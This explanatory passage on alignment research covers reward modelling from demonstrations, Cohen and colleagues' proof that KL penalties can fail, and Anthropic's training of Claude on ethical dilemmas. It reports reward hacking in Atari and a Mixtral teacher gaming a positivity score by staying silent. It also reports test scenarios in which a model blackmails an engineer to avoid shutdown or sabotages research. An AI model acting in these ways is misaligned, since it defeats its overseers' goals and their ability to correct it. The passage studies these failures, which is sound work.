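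The demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely encounters anything worth rewarding. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from preferences without demonstrations. An annotator can convey little by comparing clips of a policy that always behaves in much the same way, and the demonstrations took the learner to more varied situations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

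The demonstrations were a less reliable guide to the goal. In some runs, the experimenters automatically labelled demonstrated clips as better than the learner's early clips. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human players hadn't used the best tactic, which is to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. In Enduro, where the humans played relatively poorly, even using the demonstrations without these labels lowered the final score.

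People's preferences also introduced errors. Some runs used human contractors. The experimenters told them to judge only the visible outcome, but they tended to prefer clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped the learner in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

The experimenters then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new learners from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell, because the learners had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly, a problem known as *reward hacking*. It persisted only when the model was frozen. While the annotator was still comparing clips, exploits soon appeared among them and received low ratings. This resembles DAgger, except that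 people correct the reward in the states the learner reaches instead of correcting its actions. However, the main annotator was a program that knew the true score, and people can correct only the exploits they recognise.

### How a KL penalty can fail as a safeguard

A KL penalty needs no further judgements from people. In AlphaStar and the Minecraft program, such penalties preserved useful skills, but both programs' rewards matched the engineers' goals fairly well. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a penalty would also prevent undesirable behaviour if the reward were flawed.

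The reference policy is a clone of the instructor's policy. Cloning penalises the clone for giving low probability to actions the instructor takes, but is much less effective at ruling out actions the instructor never takes. If the reference were the instructor's own policy, such an action would have probability zero, and taking it would incur an infinite penalty. Suppose the clone instead gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A learner that always takes it then incurs a KL penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

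Cohen and colleagues studied an ideal imitator to show that better training might not remove the problem. The imitator considers every computable explanation of the instructor's behaviour, gives more weight to those that a short computer program can express, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

1. Take an event E that has never happened in the data, such as the first time the learner sees a certain kind of message.
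2. For every explanation of the instructor's behaviour, there is another that is identical until E happens and predicts near-maximal pursuit of the reward from then on.
3. The second explanation needs a somewhat longer program. If it needs Δ extra bits, the imitator initially gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. Both explanations have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of data collected before E can change this ratio.
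5. After E, the imitator therefore still gives the reward-maximising policy a weight of at least 2^−Δ. A learner can switch to that policy for a total KL cost of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

If Δ were 20, the penalty would be at most about 14 nats, however long the learner continued afterwards. The penalty depends on the length of the descriptions of the event, the reward and one further number in the calculation, not on how safely the instructor behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

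The same problem arises on the grid, where two rules fitted all 18 demonstrated moves but differed elsewhere. An imitator that can't determine which rule is right has to give some probability to both, and reinforcement learning can then favour whichever earns more reward.

#### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The learner wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original model wrote the student's. The reward was a score for how positive the student's replies sounded. The experimenters gave the learner a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, with the original model as the reference policy.

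The learner discovered that the teacher could say nothing. The student then often gave an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the learner's budget. After that, the original model assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the learner also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies.

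With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had at least as high a proportion of empty replies as shorter ones, even though their average KL per token was lower. A small average can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that engineers look at the total. When they asked another language model to compare transcripts, it preferred the original model's to the 20-nat learners' in 89 per cent of pairs and to the 10-nat learners' in 85 per cent.

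These results came from a handful of training runs on one deliberately crude reward, and the failure observed, silence, is mild. They support the claim that a learner can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty, but they do not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple. Mixtral is also far from the ideal imitator in the proof.

#### Coverage against caution

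Replacing KL with another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, would be worse. Under that limit, the policy that scores highest on a flawed reward raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for that reward, even if the clone is perfect.

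Preserving the instructor's behaviour also conflicts with what reinforcement learning needs from its starting policy. Posterior behavioural cloning gives some probability to actions missing from the data so that the learner can try them. Similarly, the guarantees for cloning in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assume a minimum action probability to keep KL divergences bounded. These small probabilities let the learner discover better behaviour when the reward is correct, but they also let it find ways to exploit a flawed reward.

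Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator. It keeps every explanation of the instructor's behaviour that remains plausible enough given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, and another gives left 0.4 and right 0.6, the imitator gives each action 0.4. With the remaining probability, 0.2, it asks the instructor for help. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the instructor would, so limiting the KL divergence of the policy trained by reinforcement learning from the imitator also limits its divergence from the instructor.

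In theory, requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system surpasses people.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Another approach is to improve what the demonstrations convey. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained versions of their language model Claude to behave well in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that a company plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

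The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. They then created a second set by instructing the model to consider its ethics while answering, and removed those instructions before training. The model refused to misbehave in both sets, but was more likely to explain why in the second. In a third set, users rather than the model faced the ethical dilemmas. They asked for advice, and the model gave careful answers based on its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

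The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average in the three kinds of test.

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3 |
| The same kind of data, larger set | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1 |
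| Advice to users, without a final rewrite of the answers | 3 million | 19 |

In the final rewrite, a model revised each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the advice was almost useless as training data, so changing the topic from the model's dilemmas to the users' dilemmas doesn't alone explain the improvement.

Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. This is risky because the test becomes less useful for detecting a problem that remains. The model trained on advice also did better in an older version of the audits, although the advice was much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained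 on those dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mainly from gaps in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary conversation, but in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations, the model falls back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

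Researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories didn't target blackmail. Adding varied instructions and unused tools to the reinforcement learning environments also made models improve faster on the tests.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for results like these. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong fits fewer characters than a refusal alone, which also fits a character that merely recognises a test. Training on the explanation may therefore provide more information about how the model should act elsewhere. Similarly, on the grid, an instructor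 who says "keep off the grass" rules out goals that are consistent with the 18 moves.

### Whether the gains last

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of training on documents about the constitution survives reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on such documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning in environments designed to make models harmless. The three trained on the documents kept their advantage over the fourth, and their alignment continued to improve.

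This is encouraging, but the rewards and the earlier training had similar aims. A harder test would use rewards that favour different behaviour, such as passing a programming test by any available means. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. Their tests also cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they did not include.

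Other research has found improvements that extend beyond the training cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But existing benchmarks could already measure these problems, and Anthropic notes that the project did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

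Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less favourable about alignment training in general, and argues that it often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, likewise calls the available tools for controlling generalisation very crude. It gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance, as a guess, that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

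Engineers may also find it harder to notice when a model has lost the intended behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who reads only the model's text could therefore miss a change in how it chooses its actions. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity.
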